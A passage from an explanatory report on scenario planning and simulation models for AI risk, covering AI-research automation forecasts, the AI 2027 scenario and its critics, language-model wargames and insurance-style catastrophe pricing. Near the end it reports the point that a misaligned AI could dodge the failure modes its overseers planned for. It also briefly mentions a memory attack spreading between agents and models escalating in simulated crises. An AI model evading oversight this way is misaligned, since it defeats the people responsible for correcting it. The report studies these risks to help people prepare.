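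The 24 per cent depends on how the supplier draws the values, so it is not a probability. The supplier gave every minute in each range the same weight. If it had given every doubling the same weight instead, so that 15 to 30 minutes got as many runs as three to six hours, the share would have risen to 32 per cent without any change in the hospitals.

A year earlier, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992), a RAND note for the US Army, had warned against relying on a best estimate. A few runs of a single model are informative if the model makes valid predictions, and can mislead badly if it doesn't. Bankes illustrates this with an invented story in which military chiefs commission the ultimate combat simulation. The programmers include every detail that might matter, so the program grows to several million lines and the staff have time to run only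 a few cases. Nobody can explain why one weapon scores better than another, and the project eventually becomes too unwieldy and collapses. The added detail made the model look realistic but not, as the chiefs had assumed, more accurate. Bankes would treat each run as an experiment that gives information about the model, and people would have to argue separately that the result applies to the world.

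### What the bad runs have in common

The last of the five steps is now called scenario discovery. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied it to water management in California. They ran a simulation many times and used statistics to pick out the cases that mattered most to the decision, which then became the scenarios. Planners using this method find out where a plan fails and then write a story about that, whereas people in a workshop write the stories first and test the plan against them.

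The statistical software usually looks for simple limits on each input. For the records agent, it might return "doubling time under two hours and response time over 12 hours". About 97 per cent of the runs that fit this description are bad, but it covers only 64 per cent of the bad runs. If the supplier raises the limit on doubling time to three hours, the description covers 79 per cent of the bad runs, but nearly a quarter of the runs that fit it are harmless. The supplier has to choose between missing more bad runs and including more harmless ones.

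In this case it can avoid the choice because, as before, only the ratio of response time to doubling time matters. A run is bad exactly when its response time is longer than about 7.6 doubling times, since 2 to the power 7.64 is 200. The supplier can therefore work out by hand, without the 10,000 runs, that an eight-hour response is too slow for any fault that doubles in less than 63 minutes. Bankes expected results like this, and thought that exploratory modelling could often end in reasoning that can be stated without mentioning a computer.

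The answer also depends on which runs the supplier counts as bad. If hospitals consider ten affected sites a disaster, 59 per cent of the runs are bad rather than 24 per cent. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* criticises earlier methods for requiring users to agree on one threshold for one measure of success, when decision makers often care about different things. It offers a version that assesses several outcomes at once.

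A single final number also leaves out how a run unfolded. Suppose the response takes 24 hours. A fault that doubles every 15 minutes reaches all 200 hospitals in under two hours, and one that doubles every three hours takes almost 23. Both runs end with 200 hospitals affected, but a supplier facing the slower fault has most of a day in which a warning would still help. In *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020) group runs whose outcomes follow a similar course over time, and then look for the inputs each group shares.

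### When the supplier updates hospitals in batches

Suppose the fault comes with a new version of the agent, and a hospital can catch it only after receiving that version. The supplier first updates 50 hospitals, then another 50 every six hours, and stops the rollout once it has contained the fault. The share of runs in which the fault reaches all 200 hospitals falls from 24 to about 10 per cent.

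In all the bad runs, the response now takes more than 18 hours, because the last 50 hospitals don't have the new version before then. For fast faults, the outcome now depends on a fixed deadline instead of the ratio. A fault that doubles every 15 minutes used to reach every hospital within two hours, but now a response within six hours always keeps the fault from reaching at least 150 of them. The batches make no difference for faults that take more than two and a half hours to double, because these spread too slowly to run out of updated hospitals.

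With eight hours between batches instead of six, no run in the range reaches all 200 hospitals, because the last batch would go out at hour 24. But every useful update, including urgent security repairs, would also take 24 hours instead of 18 to reach all the hospitals.

Both versions of the model treat doubling time and response time as unrelated, which is probably wrong. A fault that reaches 200 hospitals in two hours will prompt many phone calls, so a 24-hour response is very unlikely. Suppose the supplier always notices the fault when it has affected eight hospitals, which takes three doublings, and then needs five more hours to respond. The fault then reaches all 200 only if it doubles in less than about 65 minutes. The supplier would now benefit most from finding ways to shorten those five hours, which it could not have learned from a model in which the two times varied independently.

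### Models of AI speeding up AI research

Researchers have built similar models of a much larger process, in which AI takes over part of the work of improving AI. If that speeds up progress, the agents in planners' scenarios will be out of date sooner.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, describes a model with only eight parameters. Its main equation gives the yearly increase in S, the efficiency of AI software:

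increase in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the amount of human labour, C is the computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much adding labour and computing power helps, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, the same research effort produces half the percentage growth once software is four times as efficient.

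The feedback comes through f, because better software and more computing power let AI do more of the tasks while people concentrate on the others. When AI does half the tasks, people can put twice the effort into each remaining one, and when it does 99 per cent, a hundred times the effort. With the values METR assumes for α, however, a hundredfold increase in effort multiplies research output by only about 1.6 to 5, and the rest of the increase in output has to come from growth in computing power.

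The model's median date for AI doing 99 per cent of AI research is in 2032. METR describes the model's inputs as "basically educated guesses". One input is how much capability has to grow for AI to go from doing 50 per cent of the tasks to doing 73 per cent, which METR puts anywhere between a factor of 4.5 and a factor of 67. At the growth rates the model assumes for January 2026, that step would take between seven and 20 months.

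METR then varied one parameter at a time, and most had little effect on the date. In the model, 99 per cent automation comes after 2036 only if capability is slow to translate into automation and returns to research also diminish steeply. Scenario discovery is meant to produce this kind of result, which is probably more useful to a planner than the median because it identifies two things to measure.

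Tom Davidson's 2023 model is an earlier version of the same idea. Sarma and colleagues credit it with making explicit the assumptions behind any claim about how fast AI would take off. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds an economy in which companies decide how much to invest and growth pays for more computing power. Users can change the settings and test policies on a website. Both models use comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power advanced AI needs, but Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude.

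The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's time horizons as its reference point instead of the brain. In its three stages, AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste, and finally improves itself without human help.

| Model | Main inputs | Result | Assumption that matters most |
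|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | computing power, software efficiency, share of research tasks AI can do | human-level AI in 2040, or by the early 2030s with newer data | computing power needed to automate research |
| *GATE* | the same, plus investment and economic growth | human-level AI in 2034 | the same |
| AI Futures Project | time horizons, computing power, staff, research taste | AI that far outperforms a company's programmers in December 2031 | whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially |
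| METR | computing power, staff, software efficiency, share of tasks automated | 99 per cent of AI research automated in 2032 | diminishing returns, and how fast capability becomes automation |

The results of the first two models come from the AI Futures Project. Most of the dates are close together, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. They share the same feedback loop and similar trends in computing power, and METR based its model on the AI Futures Project's. A mistake in what they share would shift all the dates together.

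METR mainly criticizes the AI Futures Model for having 33 parameters, one of which can move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project describes many of the parameter values as intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, put his own forecast about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to set the model's starting point, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI revenue.

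At its median settings, the group's earlier model, built for *AI 2027*, predicted that an AI would outperform programmers in January 2027, about five years earlier than the new model does. About two of those years come from a smaller estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up progress. The old model's builders had unintentionally assumed that software never gets harder to improve, and the model also contained a programming error. Another year comes from counting the computing power that experiments need, and another from slower growth in computing power and staff. The last year comes from revised estimates, with only about seven months of it due to AI progressing more slowly than the old model predicted.

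The model also estimates how long it takes to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. With Lifland's settings, this takes less than a year in 26 per cent of runs, and in 57 per cent it takes at least three years or never happens. The AI Futures Project trusts this part of the model least, because the process is poorly understood. A planner could reasonably prepare for both outcomes without relying on either percentage.

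### Failures that spread through a network

The cascade formula for the records agent gives the average size of a chain of failures. A network model takes a map of which systems are connected, the chance that a failure crosses each connection, and the time each system takes to recover. It produces a range of outcomes, from failures that spread to no other system to failures that reach almost all of them.

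Suppose the 200 hospitals no longer exchange notes directly. Each sends its notes to a central exchange, which forwards them to all the others, and bad notes get across each connection one time in ten. Nine faults in ten never leave the hospital where they started. The tenth gets into the exchange, which passes it to about 20 more hospitals. On average a fault reaches three hospitals, but the supplier will almost never see one that reaches exactly three.

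The model also shows that a check would do the most good at the exchange. If the exchange rejected half of the bad notes it now accepts, large failures would be half as common. With the same check at ten of the hospitals instead, each large failure would affect an average of 0.5 fewer hospitals.

These results depend heavily on the shape of the network, which is often the input planners know least about. For AI agents, the other inputs come mostly from small experiments, such as the test of an attack on agents' memories. In that test, a minority of agents caused most of the infections, so a model that gave every agent the average infectiousness would miss the agents that spread the attack most.

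### Simulated people and organisations

Agent-based models simulate many people or organisations, each following its own rules. (The "agents" are these simulated actors, not AI agents.) The modeller specifies the rules and who can observe whom, then runs the model to see what pattern emerges when they all act at once.

One simple kind of simulation gives each actor a threshold, the number of others that must act before it does. Suppose the first of 200 hospitals switches off the records agent as soon as it hears of a fault. The second does so once one other hospital has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the last, which waits for the other 199. All 200 end up switching off the agent and working on paper. If the second hospital waits for two others instead, only the first switches off the agent, because no other hospital's threshold is met, and the remaining 199 keep using it.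 A survey of the hospitals' attitudes would show almost no difference between the two cases.

The result depends on the rules, which planners rarely know this precisely. Bankes notes more generally that a model can describe a system correctly and still be too sensitive to its inputs to predict anything. The supplier could still learn that hospitals may abandon the agent all at once, and check that there are enough paper forms and temporary clerks in case they do.

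Sarma and colleagues think agent-based models complement AI forecasts by helping people think about sharp breaks that a trend line can't show. The simulated populations mentioned earlier, through which a false belief spread, are an example that uses language models instead of fixed rules.

### Language models as players

A language model can respond to events that no programmer listed, which makes it attractive for playing a government, a company or an attacker. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play invented countries in simulated crises. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Since the models played every country, the study could not show how human leaders would have reacted to them.

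*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform under naval escort in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of the game's five stages, the AI had to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of Russian institutions, then choose one coordinated set of actions. Its instructions also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

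The AI kept up pressure without starting open conflict. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. This split the NATO players. Some wanted to press on, while others feared losing the argument in public. The AI also invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, and the players argued about how to rebut it.

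It is harder to say whether the AI behaved as people would. No human team played Russia for comparison, so the institute relied on the judgement of the attachés and four outside experts on Russia. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and economic pressure, but found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, never had its president send a personal warning to another leader, and never reacted out of proportion. Its operations also ran without the corruption, delays and bad information that hamper the real Russian military. It got some facts wrong too, such as offering better terms for gas shipments to Poland when Russia doesn't ship gas there.

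Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to language models' training on large amounts of reasoned text. The institute ran the game only once, with one set of instructions, so the result can't separate the two explanations. The contrast with Rivera's models, which escalated, suggests that instructions matter a great deal, though the two studies also differed in their models, scenarios and opponents.

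An exploratory study would vary the penalty from zero to very high, repeat the game hundreds of times and see at what level the AI's behaviour changes. The attachés couldn't play hundreds of games, so language models would have to play NATO as well, and the study would again be about how models treat one another. As a compromise, researchers could have models play both sides to find interesting openings, then give the best ones to people.

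The supplier could use a language model in the same way, to play an intruder or the managers of 200 hospitals on a Saturday morning. The simulated managers would probably be too orderly. Real managers would forget passwords, ring the wrong number and switch the agent back on because a ward was short of staff, and the supplier would have to tell the model to include such mistakes.

### When a model fits the past

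Some enormous computer models work very well, such as Bankes's examples of digital wind tunnels and programs that simulate nuclear explosions. Engineers trust them because they can compare the results with experiments. Nobody can test the supplier's model this way, because that would mean making 200 hospitals lose their records several times.

The supplier can check parts of the model, for example by timing a freeze in a drill, and can compare the model with past faults. Bankes considers such checks useful but warns that people use "valid" both for models that have passed some of them and for models that reliably predict events, and so mistake the first kind for the second.

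Suppose the supplier has had several faults that spread between hospitals, and contained each one within two hours, by which time it had reached about four hospitals. Two models fit this record. In one, the number of affected hospitals doubles every hour. In the other, it rises by 1.5 every hour, as it might if a single faulty server were sending out the bad notes.

| Response time | Hospitals reached, steady growth | Hospitals reached, doubling |
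|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 6 hours | 10 | 64 |
| 12 hours | 19 | all 200 |

More faults of the same kind would not show which model is right, because the two differ only for responses slower than any the supplier has had. Every response so far has been too fast to reveal whether affected hospitals pass on the fault themselves, which is the mechanism that matters.

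Models of AI research have the same problem. METR would have liked to test its model on the years before 2026, but thinks this probably isn't feasible, because the main effect in the model is AI doing AI research, and AI did very little of that before 2025. A model without any feedback might fit those years just as well.

The supplier could keep both models and look for decisions that make sense under either. Responding within two hours, for instance, limits the fault to about four hospitals under both models. Bankes also suggests looking for cases where competing models give different answers. For example, the supplier could plant a harmless test note in one of 200 test copies of the agent, leave them running for six hours, and check whether about ten copies have picked it up or more than 60.

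## Judging how likely a scenario is

A simulation can show how often a fault reaches all 200 hospitals under the supplier's assumptions, but not how likely those assumptions are to be true. The supplier can prepare for only some of the failures it has imagined, so it needs at least a rough idea of which are more likely. People tend to overestimate how likely a detailed scenario is and to overlook how many other scenarios lead to the same outcome.

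### Why detail makes a story less likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the longer version comes true only if the shorter one does too. Yet people often judge the longer version more likely because the detail makes it more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1983 they reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event is a special case of the first, but the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations,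 which made the break easier to imagine.

The Friday-night failure of the records agent works in the same way. Suppose the full story has ten steps, from the faulty update to the contractor who has no authority to stop the agent, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8^10 = 0.107, or about 11 per cent.

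A manager who checks the steps of a ten-step story one at a time will find each of them likely and may conclude that the whole story is too. But if each step has a 90 per cent chance, the story has only a 35 per cent chance. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the story's chance rises to 60 per cent, so small errors in estimating the steps can change the result a lot.

Many of the details make no difference to patients, such as whether the update arrives on a Friday or whether a pharmacist or a nurse notices the missing notes. If only four of the ten steps are needed for the harm, and each still holds 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 41 per cent. The supplier should therefore write the story in full but judge the likelihood of a shorter statement, such as "an update deletes current records, and nobody stops the agent for 12 hours".

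### Many routes to the same disaster

A critic could use the 11 per cent to dismiss the danger, but that would be a mistake too. The Friday story is only one way to lose the records. An intruder could take over the agent, a hospital could load the wrong retention rule, or two agents could repeatedly merge each other's files. Suppose there are 20 such routes, each with a 5 per cent chance over the next few years, and that they are independent. The chance of at least one is

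1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64 per cent.

Each of the 20 routes has only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, yet the chance of a disaster is 64 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. The chance falls to 5 per cent if one hidden flaw would set off all 20 together, and rises to 100 per cent if no two can occur in the same period. A planner therefore has to ask what the routes have in common before combining their probabilities, just as with the branches of an event tree.

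People tend to underestimate routes to failure that nobody has listed. In a 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people estimated what share of a car's failures to start came from each cause on a list. When the researchers removed three major causes, the share given to "all other problems" rose only to 14 per cent. It should have risen to about 47 per cent, judging by the answers of people who saw the full list. A supplier that writes eight careful scenarios could easily make the same mistake and treat them as nearly everything that can go wrong.

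### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding and then develops superintelligence, all within 2027. The story has many steps, and its authors knew that each one made the whole less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work events out in detail and commit to specific hypotheses, even if a particular one is unlikely. When the writing began, the story's timing was close to the median estimate of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication the team was less sure, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

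Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote a similar story in 2021 about the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten credits it with getting most things right. Among its errors, it placed American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the board game Diplomacy well after 2022, when both arrived. However, the blog's author also worked on *AI 2027*, and one success is limited evidence. If many people write such stories, a few will come close by luck, and readers will remember those.

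In early 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress moved at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. Some of the results were:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
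| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors convert the 65 per cent into dates by dividing the story's timings by 0.65. The story's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. These become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

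The 65 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. It is an average across several categories of prediction, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. This choice is reasonable, but they made it after the results were known. At 75 per cent, the same calculation would put the start of the takeoff in about August 2027.

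Some predictions also changed after publication. METR's time horizon, measured at 80 per cent success, grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the authors had shared, but that graph contained an error. The pace was 1.04 times that of a typical run of their model that matches the story. Similarly, a comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, says the low score for how much AI speeds up software research mostly reflects a lower estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start, rather than slower growth since.

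The authors graded most of their descriptive predictions as on pace, but some of these were easy to satisfy. One was that companies would "frequently" update their models, and a reader objected that nobody had defined "frequently". Another was that there would be no public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The authors list xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample, but they left the grade open because their prediction covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged. Grades from an outsider, using definitions agreed in advance, would be better evidence.

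The grading also covers the part of the story that matters least. The prediction that AI agents would order takeaway food unreliably was always safer than the prediction of a takeoff in a single year. A comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned with its developers' goals until something goes badly wrong. Progress through 2025 at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace would be consistent with a takeoff two years late or with no takeoff at all.

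### The dispute over its model

The story came with a computer model that estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply. A physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code. The main objection concerns one of the model's two ways of extending the trend in time horizons, to which each forecaster gave roughly 40 per cent of the weight. In this version, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all doublings is

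4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever the curve starts, so an agent that could do only a billionth of a second of work in 2025 would still pass any threshold in under four years. When one Reddit user ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

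titotal also criticises the authors for fixing the 10 per cent at a single value, without explaining the choice or allowing for uncertainty, even though it is one of the most influential numbers in the model. One of their arguments for faster growth was that companies now release models sooner after training them. That would make recent progress look faster than it really was, so it points the other way.

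The authors paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, dropped the argument about release dates and agreed that the graph they had shared misrepresented the model. They also conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible because moving from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than moving from one day to ten. They still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. An updated version of the model, with medians of 2029 and 2030, put the chance at roughly 25 to 40 per cent. Without the contested curve, the chance was much lower but still above 10 per cent.

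*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the disagreement is about how closely a calculation has to match past data, and that titotal asks for too much in several places. The authors add that their model is the least bad available, and that leaving out important factors because nobody has measured them would be worse. But the best available model can still be unreliable. If its result depends mainly on a number its authors chose by intuition, it shows what thoughtful people believe, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a measured trend. titotal worries that a gripping story and sophisticated-looking graphs hid this difference from the public.

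The model covers only the first step in the scenario, the arrival of superhuman coders. The authors put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40 per cent. If we assume, for illustration, that a takeoff within a year and then a loss of human control each have a 50 per cent chance of following the previous step, the whole sequence has a 6 to 10 per cent chance. This is a good reason not to treat the story as a forecast of 2027, but it is weak evidence that AI will cause no disaster, because superintelligence could arrive later or by another path, and much weaker AI could still do great harm.

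### Accurate or useful

A scenario can be accurate without being useful. If the supplier predicts correctly that its agent will delete 300 files a day at each hospital next year, nobody has to change anything. The Friday story is improbable, but it can still expose a gap in the weekend rota. The supplier can check a story's accuracy against events, but to judge its usefulness, it has to ask what it changed because of the story and whether that change would also help if something else went wrong.

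*AI 2027* has some value of the second kind even where it was wrong. Because it gives dates and numbers, its authors can measure how far events lag behind it and adjust their expectations. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI in a similar way, to choose futures worth preparing for instead of arguing about exact probabilities.

A scenario's usefulness can also become an excuse for ignoring how likely it is. A story about an earthquake under the data centre might reveal the same gap in the weekend rota, but it would be a bad reason to move the data centre. The more a preparation costs, the more its value depends on the scenario's likelihood, and the less the supplier can justify it by having learned something from the story.

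### Pricing catastrophes that have not happened

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team, with experience of insurance underwriting, estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. This separation is meant to keep the detail of the stories from distorting the probabilities.

They sort events into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. A new story moves an event from the first group to the second. The process repeats in rounds:

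1. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, writes one catastrophe as a sequence of events, with named actors and their actions.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it occurs.
3. They also update their estimates for events that have happened in the meantime.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates into one estimate of the risk people can know about.
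5. It publishes the story and the estimate, then starts again.

A good story includes a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. An AI company that monitored such requests could have alerted the authorities before anyone made the nerve agent.

The proposal depends on estimates of both a scenario's cost and its likelihood, and insurers already make the first kind. American law requires them to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions that Carpenter and colleagues quote require insurers to estimate what the attack would cost, but not how likely it is. Insurers know a lot about the cost of contaminated buildings and injured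 workers, but there is much less reason to trust them on the frequency of an attack that has never happened.

To calculate the total, the paper uses a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss of random size Z. Over t years, the expected total loss is

λ × t × E[Z],

where E[Z] is the average loss per catastrophe. At a rate of 2 per cent a year and an average loss of $50 billion, the expected loss is 0.02 × 1 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. Very different risks can have the same expected loss:

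| Rate per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 billion | $1 billion | 86% |
| 2% | $50 billion | $1 billion | 18% |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | 1% |

An insurer could check the first row against experience within a decade or two. It would probably see no cases of the third for centuries, whether the true rate was 0.1 per cent or zero.

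### What the proposal proves

Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and allows for only a fraction π of each imagined risk. They prove that this analyst's estimate of yearly losses is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × E[Z],

summed over all the imagined risks. If π is 0.3 and the process puts the expected loss at $1 billion a year, the analyst misses $700 million. The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. If the analyst gradually notices more risks without help, the advantage of the process shrinks, so the early rounds are worth most.

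These results follow almost directly from the definitions, because the paper measures the analyst's error against the estimate the process produces, not against the true risk. Suppose the underwriters put the risk at $1 billion a year and the true figure is $100 million. An analyst who counts only 30 per cent of the imagined risk puts it at $300 million, which is much closer to the true figure. The paper allows for errors in the underwriters' estimates of losses, but assumes that they average zero. If underwriters overestimate the losses in every frightening scenario, more rounds will not correct the error.

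The model also simplifies by assuming that catastrophes don't make further catastrophes more likely, that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has written it, and that the average loss is finite. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, and that damage to a power grid can spread to other sectors. They think the model could include these effects and that speculation would still help.

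The proposal's best feature is that it separates writers from underwriters, which addresses the conjunction fallacy. A writer who has spent weeks on a catastrophe is poorly placed to judge its chances. The paper shows that sceptical underwriters can stop one terrifying story from pushing the total over the threshold at which a regulator would ban or delay AI. This works only if underwriters become more careful as the imagined disaster gets larger, which the paper assumes but does not test. If they are as anxious as the writers, the process could produce an unjustified ban, especially in the first few rounds, when each story has more influence on the average.

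The paper also doesn't settle which details the underwriters should price. A bomb at one Atlanta street corner at exactly 11 a.m. has almost no chance of happening. Attacks of that general kind are more likely, but the underwriters have to decide how broadly to define that kind. For the supplier, "an update deletes twins' files on a Friday" and "an update deletes files it should keep" could cost the same but have very different probabilities. If the supplier prices overlapping scenarios separately and adds them up, it will count some losses twice.

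Nobody has run the full process, and the authors say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is worthless. Even a full run would not estimate the probability of events nobody has imagined. The authors warn that people who speculate regularly may underestimate that probability because they feel they have already covered the dangers.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Experiments have given mixed results on whether scenario planning makes people less overconfident and more open to unfamiliar futures, as its supporters often claim. Abdelwahed and colleagues also describe the evidence that it counters such biases as mixed.

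In 1993 Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. He suggested that scenarios counter overconfidence with another bias, the conjunction fallacy. A detailed story feels more likely than it is, which helps people take seriously a future they would otherwise ignore. This is useful for someone who is too sure of one outcome, but it could make someone who already worries too much about disasters judge them even less accurately.

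Framing is the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcome as a gain instead of a loss. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, framing had less effect on students who used scenario planning. It is less clear whether the result applies to managers whose own budgets are at stake.

A 2015 study by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested experienced professionals who were judging long-term investments in transport. Using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered their confidence overall, but they rated a particular investment more highly after a scenario in which it proved useful and less highly after one in which it did not. They also came to prefer flexible investments.

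The lack of an effect on confidence counts against a common claim for the method. The other results matter to anyone who commissions scenarios. If the supplier's managers read only stories in which better backups solve the problem, they will probably vote for better backups. A preference for flexibility may well be sensible when the future is uncertain, but the study did not track which investments paid off.

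### Forecasts without results

The usual way to judge a forecaster's reliability is to compare many forecasts with what happened. Sarma and colleagues explain that this fails for AGI because it would happen only once and hasn't happened yet. They cite a study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed.

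Short-term forecasts can be checked. In a survey about 2025, people expected AI to score 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best score was 81. They also expected leading AI companies' combined revenue to be about half the actual figure. But people who forecast such results accurately may not be as accurate about the 2030s. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect AGI to come late because they think test scores are a poor guide to it, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Such a person could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about AGI, or be right about AGI despite getting the scores wrong.

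The wording of a question also makes a large difference. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that gap is reasonable, since companies need time to put new machines to work, but 69 years is hard to believe. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

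RAND's researchers trust the direction of change more than any specific date, because forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved earlier. The 2022 version of the survey had put the first milestone at 2060. But they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same errors. Their review needs some care as a source because language models did the primary drafting, though the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

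### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. The clearest precedent is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. The industry turned it into a shared timetable, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues argue, without measuring the size of the effect, that optimistic forecasts about AI may likewise speed up progress by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may slow it.

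A warning can make the failure it describes less likely. If the supplier reads the Friday story, fixes the weekend rota and has no disaster, the story may have prevented the disaster it predicted. But the disaster might never have happened anyway, so a year without a failure doesn't show whether the warning made a difference.

Publishing a scenario can also help the people or AI systems it warns about. Carpenter and colleagues note that malicious people could learn from published catastrophe scenarios, and that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions its overseers have prepared for and choose ones they haven't imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for others to check and improve them.

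A partial solution is to make forecasts conditional on what people do. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening gives a decision maker little idea of whether a particular action would change that chance. The supplier could instead ask for the chance of wrongful deletions at more than ten hospitals next year if it does nothing, and again if it installs an automatic freeze. Suppose the answers are 4 per cent and 1 per cent. The supplier can use the difference to judge what the freeze is worth, but it can't check both forecasts, because it will see only the result of the choice it makes. Even if 100 similar suppliers did nothing and another 100 installed the freeze, the forecasts would imply only about four failures in the first group and one in the second, a gap small enough to arise by chance.

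## Choosing preparations and the signs that should change them

The supplier has to decide what to pay for even if nobody can give it a reliable probability. Suppose it can afford only one of two measures this year. It could monitor deletions every hour instead of every week, or it could release updates in batches, a few hospitals at a time. It works out what two kinds of failure would cost under each measure, in units of $100,000 and including the price of the measure:

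| Measure | Fast failure at all 200 hospitals | Slow failure at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Faster monitoring | 90 | 10 |
| Updates in batches | 30 | 25 |

These losses are invented. Monitoring catches a wrong setting at one hospital early, but an update that reaches every hospital overnight does most of its damage before anyone can respond to the alarm. Releasing updates in batches keeps a bad one away from most hospitals but doesn't help with a wrong local setting.

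### Choosing with and without a probability

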